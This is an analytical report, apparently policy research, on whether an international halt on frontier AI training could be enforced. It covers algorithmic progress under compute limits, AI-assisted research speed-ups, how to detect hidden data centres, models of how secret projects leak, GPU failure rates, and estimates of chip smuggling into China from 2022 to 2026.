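Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much past progress was of this kind. They took a small language model of modern design, undid its innovations one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than 2×, and all of them together by less than 10×. Including published estimates for innovations they could not test, the total reduction was under 100×. Ho and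 colleagues had inferred 22,000× for the same period.

The team then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the Transformer, the basis of current language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× at a high error level to 29× at a lower one, and kept widening. It reaches 352× when extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, which also helps mostly at large scale, adds 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct. That progress totaled 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress might have amounted to only 20×, or about 1.35× a year.

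It is a lot to hang on small experiments. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation, across about five orders of magnitude, heroic. The study also stops in 2023, and it leaves out post-training and new experiments on data. But if the finding holds, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was the reward for growing budgets, and a fixed ceiling would cut it off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version:

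capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further improvements to the algorithms have no effect until someone trains at a larger scale.

The best training methods deliver their gains in large runs, so during a halt they would help a cheat with a big secret cluster. This favours governments over small groups, which could not afford such runs. The cost of a small forbidden run might therefore fall only slowly. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that researchers may have produced methods for large runs because budgets were growing. Under a ceiling, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work below it.

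### Which progress a halt would stop

A compute limit could also prevent discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a University of Chicago team's finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft would not have prevented the discovery of the Transformer. One estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues puts the Transformer's advantage at 20× to 50× on runs of about 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of that limit. Preventing the next such discovery would require limits on research itself, which is why MIRI's draft includes them.

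Improvements in training data might be the hardest to stop. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to filtered, synthetic and specially written training data, and notes that capabilities rose over a year in which training compute grew little. Much of this work depends more on people and ordinary computers than on a giant cluster, and companies would have a lawful reason to continue it for the models they were still allowed to train.

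A ban on publishing research would hurt followers more than leaders. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes how firms far from the frontier catch up as methods spread, but notes that this could slow substantially if leading firms kept their innovations secret. As long as some progress is shared, the followers still catch up in the long run. A publication ban would probably achieve less now than it would have a few years ago, because leading firms already guard their best methods. Those firms would also keep their secrets under a ban, so a government with a leading laboratory on its territory could start a covert run with methods its rivals had never seen.

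### Help from the AI models that already exist

A halt on training would not remove the models already in use, and these are now good research assistants. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9×, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×, and including models from all developers gives 1.4×.

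*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

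If overall progress doubled, the speed-up in research labour must have been larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates its size from the METR result. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this assessment. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, so Cotra reckons that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at very roughly ten times.

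Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up will also buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how fast a hidden laboratory could work. With ten times the effective labour and an unchanged supply of chips, it would work about 3.5 times as fast as a laboratory without AI help. With a tenth of the chips it would work about 1.3 times as fast, and with a hundredth, 0.45 times as fast. AI assistance can therefore replace a good deal of hardware, but not nearly all of it, so limits on research compute would slow a cheat even if it kept its AI assistants. The tenfold figure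 is probably too high for a secret site, because it comes from a leading laboratory with its best internal models and plenty of chips to run them on.

Help from AI assistants would probably be most useful early in a halt. Cotra points out that the boost from AI must keep growing to sustain a faster pace, because each new improvement takes more work than the last. During a halt the assistants stop improving, so their effect on the pace should fade. A cheat could avoid this by first training a better assistant, and the benefit would then compound for the cheat alone.

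Existing models are also weaker at some of the work a small secret team would need most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check whether a research direction is a good choice.

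### Chips, factories and the overhang

By most estimates, hardware improves more slowly than algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues use Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip technology, as a benchmark and put it at a 32-fold improvement over ten years. If prices fell at the same rate, a computing operation would get about 1.4 times cheaper each year. That is close to the slowest estimated rate for algorithms, and an agreement that closed the chip factories would largely end this fall in prices.

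The number of chips grows much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter increases 2.5 times a year. The following estimates assume that this has been true long enough for the installed stock to grow at the same rate, and they ignore chips that wear out. If factories kept expanding output at this rate through a three-year halt, the stock would end up nearly 16 times as large. If they held output at its starting level, the stock would be almost four times as large, and if they closed, it would not grow.

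The effect of closing chip factories depends on how fast algorithms improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a cheat with a fixed share of the world's chips could do the equivalent of 27 times as much training after three years, even with every factory shut. At the 1.35× rate, closing the factories would hold the increase to about 2.5 times, whereas letting them expand would raise it to about 38 times. Controls on production therefore accomplish most when algorithmic progress is slow, and when it is fast they only delay the point at which a cheat can complete a forbidden run.

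Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power is probably outside the frontier laboratories, which a halt would target first. If a halt allowed chips outside those laboratories to keep serving customers, a government could try to switch some of them to training at short notice.

Critics of a pause call this build-up an overhang, and worry that several years of progress will arrive at once when a halt ends or breaks. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, mainly by training with far more compute. In the two simple cases it considers, a laboratory that resumes either jumps to where it would have been without the pause or continues at the old pace from where it stopped. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between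 the two, but doesn't know where.

There are good reasons to doubt a full jump. A team would do better at a 10^28 FLOP run if it had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Progress also brings in revenue, investors, staff and user data, all of which a halt would reduce. AI Impacts also observes that an overhang does no harm if the rules are stable and nobody can evade them, but a larger overhang makes evasion more rewarding. A ceiling that rises gradually would keep the gap smaller, and AI Impacts prefers that to a ceiling that ends all at once.

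### What makes a secret run more expensive

During a halt, private developers would find it harder to raise money for a forbidden training run. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) describes the largest laboratories' plans for infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. Much of that money depends on outsiders who expect better models to earn it back. An illegal model would be hard to sell openly, and a company could not describe it in a share prospectus. A government could fund a run without selling the model or attracting investors, and would need to pay for only one or two runs.

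A halt would also make it harder for trailing developers to learn from the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether firms that are outspent this heavily can compete by distilling stronger models and hiring talented people. No stronger public models would appear during a halt, so a developer that had caught up with the existing ones would have to find out for itself which ideas work and which fail.

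The loss of experienced teams is harder to judge. If companies could still run and adapt existing models, many engineers would keep their skills, and a government could keep a team together under another name. AI Impacts doubts that there is a close historical parallel, so any figure for how quickly this expertise decays would be a guess. The supply of new chips is easier to predict, because with no legal seller, a cheat must use hardware it already has or pay a black-market premium.

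All of these pressures raise the cost of a forbidden run, but better algorithms may be lowering it exponentially. Suppose that lost staff, more expensive chips and secrecy made a run ten times as expensive. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would cancel that increase in about two years. At 1.35× a year, it would take almost eight. The extra costs could therefore protect a short halt under most assumptions, but a long one only if algorithmic progress is slow or the costs keep rising.

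### Slow, middle and fast rates

Under the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and the chips would cost $1 billion at MIRI's rough price. The table holds the hardware fixed and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress. Its last date is when the run would fit on 16 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unsupervised.

All of these rates come from periods without a halt. If governments capped compute but left research alone, the safest assumption for the first years seems to be the middle rate or a higher one, because developers could still use distillation and better data. An effective ban on research could bring the rate closer to the slow one. The fastest rate can't continue for long, because within three years training a frontier model would take less than a single chip.

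| Rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s needed after 1 year | H100s needed after 3 years | Years until 16 H100s suffice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.35× | 23,700 | 13,000 | 25 | Gundlach and colleagues on progress at 10^16 FLOP, a scale far below any run a halt would forbid |
| Middle | 3× | 10,700 | 1,200 | 7 | Ho and colleagues on models up to 2023, with similar figures from Amodei and from *The Price of Progress*, which measures running costs |
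| Fast | 10× | 3,200 | 32 | 3.3 | Epoch AI's best guess including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50× |
| Fastest | 60× | 530 | Less than 1 | 1.9 | MIRI's weighted mean for catching up with existing models, which outliers pull well above the median of 16× |

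## What studies of detection say about finding hidden computing sites

As training gets cheaper, a secret site can be smaller and harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten estimate how small a site can be before inspectors are likely to miss it. They divide enforcing a halt into three tasks: stopping anyone from using monitored chips for forbidden training, ensuring new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips.

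They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute threshold falls, because inspectors don't know where to start and smaller sites leave fewer physical traces and less paperwork. Inspectors can check known chips one at a time, whatever the threshold, and can cut the power to a whole facility if they remain unsure how its operator is using it. They can also track new chips from the factory, partly because only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A very low threshold might eventually make a secret chip factory feasible, but the factory would be larger and easier to find than the computing sites it supplied.

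Koopmanschap and Barten judge only what is technically possible. A state that refused to let inspectors in could block the first two tasks at any threshold.

### How detection weakens as sites shrink

Cooling equipment is the clearest outward sign of a data centre. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside such a small building looks odd from above. Smaller clusters can use cooling equipment common on ordinary buildings.

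| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Known data centres at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged units, as on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

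The floor of about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from this change in cooling and from one test. Joshua Clymer built a program to identify data centres, and it recognised every one above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four below. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the program wasn't tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The floor is a size at which public methods have worked, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

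Records can reveal chips that satellites miss. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the facilities for only 15% of the total, but it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. According to a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, Plan A's median estimate is of the same order, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents before any detection.

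The floor also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. That range is a judgement unsupported by experiment, and they list active concealment among the gaps in their analysis. It is more relevant to a halt than the floor is, because a government that secretly broke the agreement would try to hide the site.

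### How far other studies trust physical signals

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more pessimistic about finding buildings. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which draws about as much power as 5,500 US homes. Several such clusters could also train one model together. In their example, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each do the work of one site with 100,000, and a government could afford this even if it cost 30% more. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for data centres, since fewer than 20 plants make the chips. They base their view of what a state could hide on power figures and published research, not on attempts to find real hidden sites.

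Splitting a secret training run across many sites helps to hide it, but each extra site brings in more people who could expose it. The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft left room for a network of smaller clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks and a new limit on the memory in each cluster. MIRI estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. The network would then need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely to stay secret. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, and MIRI's view on secrecy is a judgement.

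*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives people a larger role. It describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The first three still have unsolved technical problems. The other three need less preparation and can help uncover undeclared sites, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of each "unclear", partly because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Satellite images are only a supplement. The researchers, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that states could eventually become confident in verification if the technical work succeeds.

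In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions: developers can split training among small sites with little loss, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work. They still conclude that states, which could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, could do so after five years of serious effort. Without a rival's cooperation, a state can learn only the broad outline of the rival's activity, such as its investment in power and computing.

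The five-year estimate depends on installing equipment in data centres that inspectors already know about. The equipment would therefore improve monitoring of declared sites more than it would help find hidden ones. The estimate also implies that if a halt were agreed soon, monitoring would be weakest in its first years, when frontier runs still need the most chips and are easiest to spot from outside.

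Nuclear inspectors have already had to look for undeclared sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier system, which concentrated on declared nuclear facilities, missed major violations. This record leaves out any violations that were never discovered.

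### When a forbidden run would fit below the floor

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the compute needed for a violation to fall but do not calculate when it would reach their floor. A separate calculation gives a rough date. Suppose that a forbidden run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, that this number falls at a constant rate, and that the run takes place at a single site. Suppose also that inspectors find every site of 10,000 or more and none that is smaller. Then:

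years to the floor = ln(100,000 / 10,000) / ln(yearly fall in chips needed)

| Yearly fall in chips needed | Years until 10,000 chips suffice | If the cheat lets the run take four times as long | If the inspectors' floor also falls 1.2-fold a year | Years until 1,000 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| 1.2-fold | 12.6 | 5.0 | Never | 25.3 |

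The threefold rate is the middle estimate of algorithmic progress. Even modest improvements in detection make a large difference if progress is slow, but they add about five months if it is fast.

The weakest assumption is that a cheat would use a single site. If Scher and Thiergart are right that distant clusters can work together, ten sites of 10,000 chips each could carry out a 100,000-chip run, which would be at the floor on the first day. A government that could hide all 100,000 chips in one place would not have to wait either. A patient cheat is less of a problem than the table suggests, because others would have four times as long to discover a run that lasts four times as long.

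### Exposure accumulates while people know the secret

Every month that a secret site operates is another month in which somebody might talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how the risk of exposure grows with the number of insiders and the years that pass, using known scandals to estimate the rate. The later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* sets out the same approach. Each insider has a small, constant chance p of revealing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose. With N insiders, the yearly rate of exposure h and the chance L of exposure within t years are:

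h = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−h × t)

Suppose each insider has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing the site in a year. This figure is invented to show how the formula works.

| People who know | Chance of exposure within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33% | 69% | 86% |
| 50 | 5% | 14% | 22% |

These rates can be used in Gan's model of a pause. The 500-person site would produce 0.033 findings a month, slightly more than the 0.0319 needed for deterrence at the start. By month 24, that rate would be only half of what deterrence required. The 50-person site's rate would be about an eighth of the requirement even on the first day. Whistleblowers alone might therefore deter a large secret project early in a halt, if other governments believed them and acted in time. Deterring a small project would require other forms of monitoring.

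The accumulated risk of exposure also matters only until the run succeeds. Better algorithms can reduce both how many people a cheater needs and how long they must keep the secret. In the same example, 50 people working for six months have only a 2.4% chance of exposure. A long halt is more likely to expose a project that has to operate for years than one that waits and then finishes quickly.

The model probably overstates how often secrets leak, because Grimes estimated the rate from secrets that came out. It also treats insiders as independent and equally likely to talk, whereas a government can choose loyal staff and punish the rest. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, revised the equations for cases where the number of insiders changes. In the corrected version, the cumulative risk of exposure always rises with time, so dismissing staff slows the rise but cannot reverse it.

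Iran's nuclear programme gives some idea of how long a state can keep a large secret. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* dates the start of secret uranium enrichment to the late 1980s. More than a decade later, in 2002, Iran covertly moved its centrifuge work to Natanz, the programme's main site, and an opposition group exposed it soon afterwards, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. Fordow, a deeply buried enrichment plant, stayed secret for longer. The Institute for Science and International Security (2020) traces it to the Amad Plan, Iran's covert weapons project of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and says Western governments discovered it in late 2009.

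These cases include only secrets that came out, so they cannot show how long hidden programmes stay secret on average. But they show that a determined state can hide a programme for much longer than the 12 months that Gan's honest country has at the start of a pause.

### Hidden chips wear out slowly

Hidden chips break, and a cheat cannot easily replace them if inspectors track all new production. The sooner the chips fail, the more this helps inspectors. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, from Tom's Hardware, reported a claim that data-centre GPUs, the chips most used for AI, last only one to three years under heavy use. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the claim to an interview with an unnamed Google architect and argued that the available data suggests they last longer.

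The best long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a US supercomputer. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) describes nearly seven years of operating data, from 2012 to 2019. Of 19,319 GPUs, 1,127 had a first failure of one major kind and 3,093 of another, according to *SSH-Net* (2026), so about 22% failed at least once. Temperature seems to affect how long GPUs last. Goedecke reports that in the best-cooled part of the machine, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years, and between about 60% and more than 90% survived six, depending on their position.

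Newer chips draw more power and may fail sooner. Meta recorded chip and memory faults over 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s. Tom's Hardware calculates that about 9% of the chips would fail in a year at that rate, although some of the faults may have interrupted the run without destroying a chip. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on a system that includes A100s and H100s, and projects that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. The owner of a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would then have to obtain and hide 500 to 2,000 spare chips as well.

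Commercial obsolescence would matter less. Epoch AI found that, among designs since Nvidia's V100, the median chip was last used for a frontier model 3.9 years after its release. Developers usually switch chips because better ones are available, so if a halt stopped the supply of better chips, a cheat would have good reason to keep using the old ones.

If a hidden stock lost a constant 9% a year, half of it would still work after a little more than seven years. At Titan's average rate of first failures, losing half would take about 20 years. Algorithmic progress can easily outpace this wear. Even with the 9% loss, the stock could do more useful training each year if methods improved by more than about 10% annually.

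### What a continuing search must achieve

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock cannot grow after that. Inspectors also need to find each site only once, because they can then dismantle it or keep it under watch. If the first search missed some chips, those chips would remain hidden into later years, but inspectors could keep searching as the hidden stock shrank.

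Inspectors would have to shrink the hidden stock of chips faster than better algorithms made the remaining chips more useful. If algorithms improve r-fold a year, discovery and wear must together remove at least 1 − 1/r of the stock each year to stop its training power from growing. That is 17% at 1.2-fold, 33% at 1.5-fold and 67% at threefold. If wear removes 9%, inspectors would have to find about 8%, 27% and 63% of the surviving chips each year. A well-funded inspectorate looks able to find 8%, but 63% would mean finding most of the remaining chips every year, after it had probably found the easiest sites.

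These figures would be higher if new chips were still being smuggled. Inspectors would have to find those chips too, and no single search would be enough.

### The cost of looking for smaller sites

Extending the search from 10 MW sites to 0.1 MW sites would raise the number of known data centres in scope from roughly 1,000 to between 10,000 and 30,000. Inspectors checking electricity records would already have to distinguish AI clusters from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines at 10 MW. At 0.1 MW, they would have to search among millions of US commercial customers, including many with refrigeration that runs all day.

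More candidates mean more false alarms. Suppose five secret sites exist and a screening method catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. Among 1,000 candidates, it would flag four secret sites and about ten innocent ones. Among 30,000, it would still flag four secret sites, but also about 300 innocent ones, each of which might need a visit. These error rates are invented, but the burden on innocent owners grows whenever the number of candidates rises faster than the test's accuracy improves.

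Those owners would include universities and hospitals. One of the four facilities that Clymer's program missed was a small university cluster. Most data centres also have little to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that non-AI work accounts for more than 80% of the industry's power use, which is another reason they prefer to track chips.

Some inspection methods are more intrusive than others. Security cameras reveal relatively little, but rerunning part of an operator's work to check what it did can expose commercial or military secrets. If people could pool gaming chips for a forbidden run, inspectors might also need to monitor consumer hardware. Scher and Thiergart think the danger from AI would usually outweigh these drawbacks, but governments would still have to accept them. In the most favourable case they describe, inspectors could concentrate on the world's 50 largest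 data centres, but they think inspectors will more likely have to monitor much more computing power, especially as time passes.

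## Chip smuggling under US export controls, 2022 to 2026

Inspectors could search for hidden chips once and then concentrate on known sites, but only if new chips stopped leaking out. The best evidence on leakage comes from the United States, which has used export controls since October 2022 to try to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. These controls are the closest real case to the hardware side of a halt, though they are a hard test because only the US government, and not China's, wants them to work.

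### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Its October 2022 rules barred exports to China of chips that matched Nvidia's A100 in both computing speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling there by making versions with slower connections. A year later, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) predicted that the incentive to smuggle would grow. The performance limit was fixed, so each new generation of chips would widen the gap between what China could buy legally and what everyone else could buy. Chinese buyers would also pay more as AI became more useful.

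BIS tightened the rules later that month, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for H20s. By then, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed study of the smuggling, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of them, with the capacity of about 220,000 H100s. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself.

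The United States later loosened its rules further and let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Washington still allows these sales case by case, but that Nvidia has stopped selling the chip to China. Sales of the next generation of chips, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, remain banned.

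By mid-2026 the US was tightening its rules again. New guidance required a licence for any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer was registered, according to *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技. A broader rule took effect on November 19. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two main changes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American. They also need a licence to send the chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold for a large amount is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

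### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one based on chips that went missing from legal supply chains outside China and the other on the dealers who sell them inside China. Almost every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the cases of diversion alleged in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The size of the increase depends on the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has come to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured this rate, and Epoch AI based its assumption partly on the detection rates for tax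 evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

The estimated total depends heavily on that assumption. In a simplified calculation, taking the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two largest cases, and its 80% median for the accuracy of reports, reduces the 282,000 to about 150,000. If that is a quarter of the true total, smugglers diverted about 600,000 H100-equivalents. If it is a tenth, they diverted 1.5 million, and if it is 80%, about 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

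The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Journalists found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150. It assumes that each dealer sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year and that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two simulations, Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The combined interval is narrower than either of the others, but this is partly a result of the averaging. The two estimates are also not fully independent, since five alleged cases appear in both sets of evidence.

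Two earlier estimates are lower but well within the same range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure to estimate the 2025 total. The table compares them with Epoch AI's numbers. The table's 2023 figure is Grunewald and Aird's estimate, which predates the October tightening of the controls.

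| Year | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents, Epoch AI (90% interval) | H100-equivalents, earlier estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hundreds | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 103,000 (CNAS model) |
| 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) |

The estimates differ mainly over which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes that more were older H100s. Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

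In 2023 Grunewald and Aird estimated that smugglers who aimed for large quantities could move about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if enforcement did not improve, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000, about 50 times their central forecast and above the top of their interval.

Single orders were also large enough to matter under a halt. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. On the assumptions used earlier, 300 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in a little over three months. The largest broker order in Epoch AI's list, for 4,800 H100s, could reach 10^25 FLOP in two months. Assembling the 100,000 chips needed for a frontier run would be much harder, because the smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers.

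### Why the total tripled in 2025

Smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of chips grew by only about two-thirds. The rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. If the mix of chips had been the same in 2025 as in 2024, the total would have been about 263,000 H100-equivalents instead of 480,000.

Computing power sold worldwide has also been growing, by about 2.5-fold a year. If smuggling had only kept pace, it would have reached roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. The difference between that and the estimated 480,000 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Smugglers may therefore have been taking a fairly constant share of a growing supply, which is less alarming for a halt that froze chip production.

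The Financial Times found that about $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US restricted the H20, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction, which suggests that legal chips replaced some smuggled ones. It is unclear whether black-market demand recovered after China blocked the H20.

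The B200 was reaching the market in the same months, which weakens that evidence. It was the most sought-after chip among the dealers, and exporting it to China was illegal with or without the H20 restriction, so some of the $1 billion in sales would probably have happened anyway.

For most of this period, Chinese companies could also legally rent banned chips in other countries' data centres instead of smuggling them in. Epoch AI's estimates leave those rented chips out. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals and could push some customers towards smugglers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that one reseller has already attributed a surge in B300 sales to the rule. A reseller has an interest in talking up demand, but the effect is plausible. A halt that banned ordinary commercial use of AI along with training might have a similar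 effect.

### The price of a banned chip

The black-market premium was modest at first. Epoch AI puts resale prices in the smuggling cases it studied at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one order reported in 2024, the buyer paid $103 million for servers worth about $50 million.

Prices in China rose sharply in 2026. The best series covers servers with eight B300 chips. In June, TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that dealers' prices had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan. 快科技 put the price that month at more than 8 million yuan, compared with about $400,000 in the United States. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) reported that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million by late November.

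| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | $550,000 | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | Nearly $1 million | 2.5 |
| June 2026 | More than $1.1 million | 2.8 |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |

The first three multiples use the $400,000 US price from June. Ferreira's multiple implies a US price of $570,000 to $680,000, so the November servers may have been a more expensive configuration. Ferreira's figure is also the top of the range that sellers asked. Prices still clearly rose, including for old hardware. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000 by June, and that buyers were repurposing gaming chips. If a halt cut off new supply, old chips would probably hold their value in the same way.

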